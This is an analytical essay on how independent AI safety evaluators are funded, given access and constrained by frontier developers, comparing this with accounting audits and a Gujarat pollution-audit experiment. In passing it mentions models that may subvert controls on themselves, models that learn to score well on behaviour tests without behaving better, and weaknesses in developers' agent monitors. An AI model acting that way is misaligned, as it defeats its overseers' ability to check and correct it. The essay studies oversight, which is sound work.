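- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety documentation for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated GPT-4o.
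- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited in the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his recent employment.

All of this was public. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's report, and METR had announced in its 2025 progress report that Cunningham came from OpenAI. Bak-Coleman also writes, in his first article, that his concern is with the structure and not with anyone's intentions. The cases don't show that a tie changed a finding, but they do show that a reader could go through a completed checklist and miss facts that most people would want to know. To learn that Cunningham came from OpenAI, the reader would have had to look in a different document.

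Few people understand frontier models, and many of them have worked for a developer, so a ban on former employees would leave evaluators short of expertise. But that risk doesn't justify leaving their employment history off the Forum's checklist, because the *PNAS* rule only requires disclosure, which would take an evaluator a line or two per person.

Section 2.2 excludes control by the company under evaluation but not by its competitors, so OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator of Anthropic, or vice versa. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not forbid the arrangement. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and minority investors often have little.

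Medical bodies treat such ties more strictly. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write guidelines, they count a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a competing drug or device. A member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluator could quite easily adopt the same rule for individuals, but it would not help when the whole organisation has the tie. The Forum's letter handles that case better than AEF-1 does. It excludes ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, which would cover a competitor, but it leaves open whether a small shareholding counts as ownership.

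Bak-Coleman's criticism of AEF-1's length is less convincing. He observes that the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors fits on about a page, while AEF-1 runs to 19. But AEF-1 also covers access and transparency, which a journal's policy on authors doesn't need to. His criticism of its 39 references is stronger. Almost all are about AI, although medicine has a large literature on how conflicts of interest distort research, and about a third are to work by AEF-1's own contributors.

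He also lists two gaps that better questions about staff would not close. The first concerns donors with stakes in AI companies. The second concerns future access, since an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to please the company. Disclosing that reason would tell readers almost nothing, because every evaluator of a private model has it.

### The auditors' own rules

Evaluators also have their own policies, and METR's includes a broader test than AEF-1's employment question. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the people involved contributed to the assessment. They then consider whether a reasonable person with no connection to METR would, after reading this, have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports.

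METR's test resembles the accountants' idea of independence in appearance. It works even for types of conflict that nobody foresaw, and a job offer, a former employer or a sister's shares could all fail it. Its weakness is that METR's own staff have to imagine what an outsider would think, and people who work closely with developers may get used to ties that would surprise a stranger. Bak-Coleman turns the test against METR with an argument that is also about appearances. He invites readers to imagine that the developers were BP and Shell and that a charity funded by oil money had paid for the evaluators, in which case many would trust the result less.

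Other organisations set different rules, especially about money. METR takes no payment from AI companies. Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, as well as other grants or investments from those companies, and anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation. Apollo reasons that a healthy evaluation industry should resemble larger, established ones, where auditors expect to be paid.

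Developers also have their own criteria. Anthropic wants evaluators that hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer could meet Apollo's conditions but fail Anthropic's. METR, Apollo and Anthropic all appear to oppose payment for a favourable result, but they do not share a view on ordinary fees.

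Public bodies have begun to consider who is qualified to audit AI. The European Union's AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports the results.

The most formal standard for AI auditors is ISO/IEC 42006, which two international standards organisations published in 2025. It sets competence and impartiality requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, which are organisations' policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001, specifies what those systems must contain. A certificate can therefore give some assurance that a company has a process for assessing risks and follows it, but it does not establish that a particular model is unable to help someone make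 a weapon.

### Why method lags behind

AI evaluators have few common methods to follow. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because developers don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that an auditor could show to be true or false. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Developers publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but a model may have learned in training to do well on those tests without behaving better elsewhere.

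Better access gives an evaluator more evidence, but someone still has to decide how much of it would justify an alarm. In METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, the evaluators had unusually deep access, yet much of the evidence they saw had several plausible interpretations. METR acknowledged that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about what it meant overall.

Governments have made a modest start on shared standards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose earlier name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, includes Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its representatives met industry and technical experts in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026) reported a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluations, which are tests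 that software can run and score without a human tester. The network published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) the following July. According to UK AISI, the British member, the document is the network's first such guidance and should make different evaluators' results easier to compare.

The guidance covers only automated evaluations, which leaves out much of what auditors now do. An embedded evaluator may interview staff, read incident reports or spend weeks trying to get past a company's monitoring. Network members still had open questions about how to test AI agents when they completed the document.

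NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed a general standard for testing and evaluating AI, but does not expect it to prescribe specific methods, because both the technology and the ways of testing it are changing too fast. The same concern may apply to anyone setting standards, since a rule that required today's best test could force auditors to keep using it after it no longer suited newer models. The drawback of waiting is that each auditor continues to choose its own balance between false alarms and missed dangers.

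Some standards cover how evaluations are reported. METR staff helped with STREAM, which sets out what developers should publish to show that an evaluation was rigorous. It starts with evaluations related to chemical and biological weapons. Specialists can use the published information to judge a test for themselves. This is more practical than agreeing on one correct test, but it helps only readers who know the subject.

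Auditors and developers also differ on how much an audit should examine. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' association, describes outside assessment as a complement, "where appropriate", to the work of a company's internal teams. Those teams first assess whether a model has a dangerous ability and then whether the safeguards are adequate. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, has a much longer list of what an audit should cover. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* summarises that list as deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour such as deleting important files, failures to protect sensitive data, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. A company could pass a thorough audit based on the shorter list even if no one had examined half of the items on the longer one.

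Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how much assurance an audit provides. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a system, while AAL-4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels grade the audit, not the company, so a dangerous developer could receive a damning report at AAL-4.

A lay reader could learn from a label of this kind how deep an audit went, but not whether the auditor was more like A or B.

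### What "independently evaluated" tells a reader

The phrase "independent evaluation", used loosely, can cover a wide range of work, as three examples from METR show. The description of METR's role in the second example comes from METR (2026), a summary of its work on Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release.

| Work | What METR had to go on | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| Early work on GPT-4 and Claude | Less access than a proper audit would need | METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies |
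| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Mostly information from Anthropic, plus a few tests of its own | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the final text |
| Anthropic's research, October 2026 | Deep access to the company | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had, and whether this mattered |

For Mythos 5.1, the information from Anthropic included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten working days of access to the model for its own tests. It was not paid, and because it approved the final text, it could presumably have refused changes it thought misleading. But readers can't see what Anthropic changed. The Forum's letter, published less than three weeks later, would require auditors to have full editorial control. METR described its arrangement with Anthropic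 in a note above its summary, so anyone who read the note would know how much weight to give the text, but someone who saw only the words "independent evaluation" in a news story would not.

From the phrase alone, a reader can infer that an outside organisation did some work on the model or the company, but not that the model did well or that the evaluator saw more than the developer chose to show it. If the evaluator has truthfully completed the AEF-1 checklist, the reader can also infer that the developer did not control the evaluator and that nobody on the evaluation was working for the developer at the time. The reader would need to look elsewhere to learn whether anyone had recently worked for the developer or had a pending job offer from it. A statement about redactions also helps, because it shows whether the missing material could have changed the reader's mind.

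Readers of an evaluation report will find it hardest to learn how likely the evaluator was to miss a danger, unless the report includes the equivalent of a toxicologist's positive control, which is a test on a substance already known to be toxic.

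## What do AI auditors depend on developers for?

An auditor needs a frontier developer's cooperation at almost every stage of its work. The developer grants legal permission for the work, supplies the models and records, and often provides free computing or pays a fee. It usually has some control over what the auditor publishes, and it decides whether to invite the auditor back. The two also compete for the same small pool of staff.

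These dependencies can influence an auditor even if the developer never makes a threat. Auditors know which findings a company would dislike, and they can adjust their plans or wording without being asked. Several of the parties to the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with outside evaluators in autumn 2026 published their terms, which show where the pressure could come from.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

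Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, will evaluate Anthropic's models, try to make them misbehave and test their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

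Six METR employees work at Anthropic, using its equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes their access as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, but it can require redactions.

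The first phase of embedding at OpenAI, which OpenAI announced on 16 November, involves four evaluators with narrower assignments:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They want to know whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
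- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. Within that run, METR will set its own priorities. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a METR assessment of its monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, checking how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
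- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models to help monitor and debug training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that the last of these "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". He has a point, because work that mainly helps the developer's own staff is closer to consulting than to auditing, though it may well make models safer.

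The terms of four of the agreements compare as follows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Investment planned over five years | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Meant to be comparable to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
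| Money | METR takes no payment; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Anthropic pays; each company expects to invest at least $1 billion | Apollo generally charges a market price | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Publication | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto | No common standard for reporting yet | OpenAI can request redactions; extra conditions apply to what employees say | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

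### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's account

Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's arrangements fall short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised, although he approves of the evaluators OpenAI chose and notes that it invited them voluntarily. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI says that, depending on what each evaluation needs, assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the responsible engineers. It also says the programme fulfils its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise when making it.

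The complaint about access is correct for now, but OpenAI may still provide the access it promised. It calls the pilot a first phase, and has agreed with Transluce that they intend to follow it in early 2027 with a fuller assessment based on "broader and deeper embedded access".

### Models and records

An auditor with little access has to rely on the developer to tell it what it can't find out itself. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 through the API, the interface through which customers' software uses a model. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to establish an upper limit on what the model could do, but the model did too well for the tasks to show one. METR still judged Mythos 5 roughly as capable as the trend in earlier models would predict, and a small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic supported this.

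Anthropic may have chosen that evidence fairly, but an auditor in this position can't easily tell a fair selection from a flattering one, because it doesn't know what the developer left out.

Access also shapes which questions an auditor asks. During its pilot, Transluce can request more material, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This is a good arrangement because a public refusal is embarrassing. But Transluce can't request records it doesn't know about, and it will learn what exists largely from OpenAI. In a six-week project, an auditor is also tempted to work on the files that arrive on the first day instead of spending two weeks arguing for better ones.

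### Money and computing

METR's donors committed about $71 million in the six months before mid-August 2026. Anthropic is expected to invest an average of at least $200 million a year alongside Accenture. If other developers spend on a similar scale, auditors that accept developers' money could grow much faster than those that refuse it.

Accenture's own billion-dollar investment also creates a dependency. Once it has hired and trained people to evaluate frontier models, it will want customers for their work, and only a few companies build such models. Its managers could realize, without being told, that an unusually harsh report might lose them one of those customers.

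Auditors that work without a fee may still need free computing or model access, as METR and Transluce do. This seems more innocent than a fee, since nobody gets richer, but the amount of computing can decide what an auditor finds. Suppose a model sabotages its work once in every 10,000 tasks. An auditor who can afford 1,000 test runs has about a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour even once:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 10%

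With 30,000 runs, the chance of detecting the behaviour rises to about 95%. A developer that provides the smaller budget, perhaps because its own researchers need the machines, makes a clean result much more likely without knowing whether there is anything to find. If the auditor reports only that it found no sabotage, readers can't take the smaller budget into account. The auditor can correct for this by also reporting how rare a behaviour its tests could have detected.

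### The next invitation

There are few frontier developers, so auditors work with the same ones repeatedly. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or sections of them, and evaluated several Anthropic models before release. Anthropic had to agree to each review and evaluation. If it had disliked one review, it could have been slower to arrange the next, and METR might never have known why.

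This problem is particularly awkward for Transluce, which may be writing up its findings about OpenAI while negotiating with OpenAI for better access. Its pilot will finish in January, and it has not yet settled the details of the larger assessment with OpenAI. Transluce's staff may handle this with complete integrity, but a longer first agreement would have avoided the difficulty.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, to allow meaningful scrutiny by outsiders. A continuous arrangement would have another advantage, because a developer would have to end it openly, whereas it can simply let the last in a series of short projects expire.

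METR's experience suggests that an auditor can criticize a developer and still be invited back. In March 2026, METR reported several new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and in October Anthropic gave it deeper access. METR published similar findings about OpenAI on 22 October, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor less than four weeks later. This is encouraging, but developers have reason to welcome reports of flaws in their monitoring because they can then fix them. A report that a finished model was too dangerous to release would harm a developer far more, and would be a harder test of the relationship.

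### Staff and careers

People who can evaluate frontier models often have the skills to work for the companies that build them. An evaluator who might want such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with a developer, even without an offer. A job was a more concrete possibility for the METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic.

A whole organisation can face the same temptation. Mowshowitz relays a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. Still, its owners now know that a company whose models Goodfire examines might pay a very large sum to buy it.

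A developer can also influence which of an auditor's staff do the work. OpenAI must approve the members of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. A company needs such checks before it gives outsiders access to its unreleased models. But the same power would allow it to reject someone known for harsh reports, and an auditor that wanted to start on time might not propose that person.

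OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" in its protocols for embedded assessments. In other professions, cooling-off periods usually stop people from moving between an auditor and its client for a set time. They delay a move to a developer, but an auditor's staff can still be attracted by the prospect of working there eventually.

### Legal permission and what employees may say

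Auditors need the developer's legal permission for some of their work. Testing for dangerous abilities often means trying to make a model do things that the developer forbids ordinary users to attempt, and embedded evaluators see trade secrets. An auditor that exceeds that permission could end up in court, so its lawyers will probably advise it to stay well within its limits. A vague confidentiality clause may therefore lead an auditor to withhold more than the developer intended to protect.

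An engineer may be the only person who can tell an auditor that a monitor often fails or that managers ignored a warning. Under the terms that Apollo Research announced, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

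Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If Apollo has access to the monitor's logs, it can check them and publish what it finds. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the claim.

This rule is sensible because employees can be mistaken or pass on gossip, and an auditor should look for confirmation anyway. But a request for attestation would reveal to OpenAI what someone had said. If only three people knew about the monitor, managers could probably guess who had been talking. An engineer who foresaw this might say nothing, and Apollo would then have no refusal to report.

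Employees who speak to auditors without permission take a larger risk. OpenAI has dismissed researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with METR. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and an employee who thinks an auditor should have a document may be wrong. But even a justified dismissal may make colleagues more guarded, including in interviews the company has approved.

Whistleblower protections are of limited help here. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* prohibits retaliation against employees who raise issues and recognises their right to make disclosures to government agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. That right does not cover disclosures to METR, which is a private nonprofit. An employee with evidence of a safety problem may therefore have clearer protection when taking it to a financial regulator than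 to the people best able to understand it.

### The right to publish

Some redactions do little harm. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it removed some material from its public report after OpenAI's review. Lucas Sato of METR said the removed material consisted of details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said the removals didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone. He thought such a review was reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as "a robust formal oversight artifact".

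Embedded evaluations are supposed to be closer to oversight, so restrictions on them matter more. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These safeguards are reasonable, but information can be both confidential and unfavourable, and outsiders would have trouble telling why OpenAI wanted it redacted.

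Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it has agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though the risks of internal use were a main reason for embedding evaluators. Transluce's staff will be able to study at least one such model, but the public will learn nothing specific about it from their report. The staff might therefore reasonably spend more of their six weeks on released models, where their findings can inform more people.

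Even if the public does not see all of Transluce's findings, the unredacted version will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Legislators may have no better access to redacted information than the public has. In November 2026, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about its redactions to METR's assessment of the company's research. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

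### How the agreements compare with the Forum's letter

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September groups its demands under five conditions: independence, a variety of evaluators, openness about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and the same level of access as the developer's senior risk staff.

Accenture has trouble meeting the independence condition, which rules out evaluators that have other significant business with the developer. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture to promote Claude to large companies, and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. This is plainly significant business, even though Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic. METR and Transluce meet the condition much better, because neither takes payment for its embedded work.

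Anthropic works with SecureBio, METR and Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. OpenAI has four evaluators, but their first assessments focus on whether its models are aligned and its safeguards work. The Forum wants evaluators to cover a range of priority risks and to be free to publicise disagreements with each other and with the company's staff.

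The evaluators have generally been open about their arrangements with developers. Transluce disclosed in its announcement who pays for what and who settles disputes. But the redaction terms are looser than the letter's short list of permitted reasons. Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from METR's assessment of its research, and Transluce has agreed to similarly broad wording. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so this wording gives the developer a great deal of discretion.

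Protection from retaliation is the hardest condition to judge from the outside. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. That should help with a dispute over a particular document, but it doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will go ahead with the larger assessment in 2027. The letter calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, and METR's donors come closest to providing it.

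METR's access at Anthropic comes close to meeting the fifth condition, while Apollo's and Transluce's access at OpenAI is more limited. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity, and within eight weeks of its publication Transluce had accepted less than the letter asks for. This was probably sensible, because some access is better than none and Transluce was candid about the gap. It also shows that even a respected evaluator has little bargaining power when only the developer can grant access.

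### Deeper access and more to lose

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The point about access, at least, seems right. METR tested Mythos 5 but could not establish a limit on the model's abilities, and more independence would not have changed that.

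Of two METR reviews published 16 days apart, Anthropic redacted only the one for which METR had deeper access. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based solely on an internal Anthropic document. Its contract gave Anthropic more power than the contract for the second, including the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic removed nothing. For the second, the assessment of Anthropic's research, METR had much deeper access, and Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. The most likely explanation is that METR's reviewers had seen much less that Anthropic wanted to keep secret when they wrote the first review.

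Deeper access also gives the developer more to take away. A researcher who tests a public model with an ordinary account can publish a damning result and carry on with another account or another model. An embedded team has spent months learning the company's systems and getting to know its staff, and much of that effort would be wasted if the company ended the arrangement. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, which is correct because the arrangement is voluntary.

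Revoking METR's access would hurt Anthropic too. Amodei publicly committed to embedded evaluators, and expelling them after a critical report would make people more likely to believe the report. This probably protects METR against sudden expulsion, but less so against a gradual decline in access, in which documents arrive later, meetings become harder to arrange and the next agreement has a slightly narrower scope. The evaluators might not know whether they were being punished or Anthropic's staff were just busy.

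Security makes the trade-off harder to avoid. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key to publicly available models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but such incidents give developers a legitimate reason to be careful about what they let off their premises. Charnock and colleagues count stronger security as an advantage of embedding, but evaluators who use a developer's equipment on its premises rely on the developer even for their tools.

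An auditor is in a stronger position if it can do useful work without the developer's help. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. Other researchers can rerun a repeatable test on a released model without permission. Transluce plans to continue its fully public research and its investigations of incidents while it works inside OpenAI. Such work can't reveal what happens during a secret training run, but an auditor known for it is harmed less if a developer stops inviting it in.

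## Does being chosen and paid by the audited company change what auditors find?

In most industries where researchers have been able to check, being chosen and paid by the audited company does change what auditors find. Companies have long hired outsiders to verify their accounts, measure their emissions and rate their bonds. Researchers have compared some of these outsiders' verdicts with independent evidence, and the clearest comparison comes from polluting factories in India. The evidence from company accounts is more mixed, probably because accountants often have a lot to lose from a bad audit.

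### The auditor's calculation

An accountant with a new client spends much of the first year learning how the company keeps its books. Accounting firms often charge less than that first audit costs them, which is called low-balling. They recover the money through profits on later audits, because a firm that already knows the books can do the work more cheaply than a rival could. Economists call these profits quasi-rents.

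DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, used quasi-rents to explain why auditors might give in to clients and why many don't. An auditor that loses a client loses the quasi-rents too, so it has a reason to keep the client happy. But if someone catches it approving false accounts, it may lose its other clients as well. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez (2020), in *Addressing the Auditor Independence Puzzle*, turn this argument into a formula. In a slightly more general form, an auditor is tempted to soften a report when

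qR > pL

- *q* is how much more likely the auditor is to lose the client if it reports honestly.
- *R* is the value today of the future business it expects from that client.
- *p* is the probability that someone later exposes the softened report.
- *L* is what exposure would cost the auditor, including other clients, fines, damages and perhaps its licence.

Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez assume that an auditor who reports honestly always loses the client, so q is 1 in their model. They include only the quasi-rents from the auditor's other clients in L.

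Suppose an accounting firm has 20 clients, each worth $1 million in future profit. One of them has overstated its earnings, and reporting this would raise the chance that the client dismisses the firm by 40 percentage points, which costs the firm $400,000 on average. If the firm keeps quiet and the truth comes out, it will lose the other 19 clients, worth $19 million. With a 5% chance of exposure, keeping quiet costs $950,000 on average, so the firm does better to report. Keeping quiet would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure were below about 2%.

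Now suppose the firm still expects $20 million in total, but half of it comes from the client with the false accounts. Honesty would cost the firm $4 million on average, while keeping quiet would cost it 5% of the other $10 million, or $500,000. Honesty would cost less only if the chance of exposure exceeded 40%.

This is why selling consulting services to audit clients can be a problem. If every client buys consulting in the same proportion, R and L rise together and the balance between them doesn't change. But if one client buys far more than the others, the auditor has much more to lose by upsetting that client.

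The auditor's incentives also depend on who can end the contract. If managers can, an auditor that wants future business has a reason to please them. If shareholders really chose the auditor, the same desire for business would give it a reason to be strict, because they could dismiss it for missing a fraud. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez doubt that this happens much in practice. Even where the law requires a shareholder vote, shareholders usually approve a choice that someone else has made.

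### Auditors who believe themselves honest

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that most auditors under pressure slant their conclusions without noticing, a process it calls "moral seduction". On this account, the auditor described by the formula, who knows the accounts are wrong and works out whether to say so, is the exception.

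People with a stake in a conclusion tend to look for evidence that supports it and to examine evidence against it more critically. Moore and colleagues cite research in which professionals had the same biases as everyone else. They also describe two features of auditing that could make these biases worse.

Auditors mostly judge statements that the company has already drafted, and people are more willing to accept someone else's slanted proposal than to make one themselves. An auditor who objects also disappoints people it works with every day and may lose income soon afterwards, while one who goes along faces only some chance of disgrace, perhaps years later.

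Small concessions can grow. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who lets a client keep an accounting practice that is barely permissible. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it. By the fourth year, both are hiding what they did.

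If this is right, the threat of punishment will deter auditors less than the formula implies, because p and L can't deter people who don't think they are doing anything wrong. Investigators may also search for proof of corruption and find none. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) held hearings in 2000 on whether consulting work was compromising auditors, the industry's lobbyists replied that nobody had shown a single audit to be tainted. Moore and colleagues answer that an auditor with no corrupt intent would never write an incriminating memo. That is fair, but it makes unconscious bias nearly impossible to prove or disprove in any one audit. Detecting it requires comparing many audits done under different conditions.

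Smith School of Business' *Auditor's Dilemma* describes an experiment in which researchers gave highly experienced auditors a case about a client in merger talks. In one version, the client's managers asked the auditor to consider its proposed corrections in light of the merger. In the other, they told the auditor to waive any further corrections and said it would keep the work if the talks succeeded. Pressure from the client made the auditors scrutinise aggressive accounting less, and so did pressure from their own firm. The case was hypothetical and nobody's job was at stake, so the effect might be larger or smaller in a real audit.

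An earlier MIT Sloan Management Review article, *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, went further and called impartiality impossible "under current institutional arrangements". The obvious test is to change those arrangements and see whether auditors' findings change.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The plant hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose their licence for a false report, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

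*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audit reports unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one would have cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

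The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 of the plants for the new system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. At the 233 plants, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
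- Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. For soot and dust, the plants' own auditors had reported 93% of readings within the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers'. An auditor inventing numbers would have had good reason to choose that range, since a reading just under the limit attracts little attention.

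Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a Harvard Business School summary for managers, says that audits were 80% more likely to be falsely favorable when the factory chose and paid the auditor. That understates the difference, because an 80% reduction means that false reports were about five times as common under the old system.

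Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, including 15 in the second year. The same firms reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so they already knew how to measure pollution properly, and the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants under the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. This result is less secure than the one about the auditors, because a few extremely dirty plants account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came mostly from the worst polluters. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those plants, so they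 had the most to lose from accurate reports.

### Which change made the difference?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though they have some weaker evidence about individual changes.

| Change | Likely effect on the auditor's calculation | Evidence of a separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment and payment from a central fund | The plant can't dismiss the auditor or withhold its fee, so q and R fall | None |
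| Higher fee | The auditor can afford to take the readings, and has more to lose if the regulator bars it | None, though extra income alone can't explain the result |
| Repeat measurements | p rises | Tentative: after a recent check, auditors were also more accurate at plants under the old system |
| Bonus for accuracy | Inaccurate readings cost the auditor money, so L rises | Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately |

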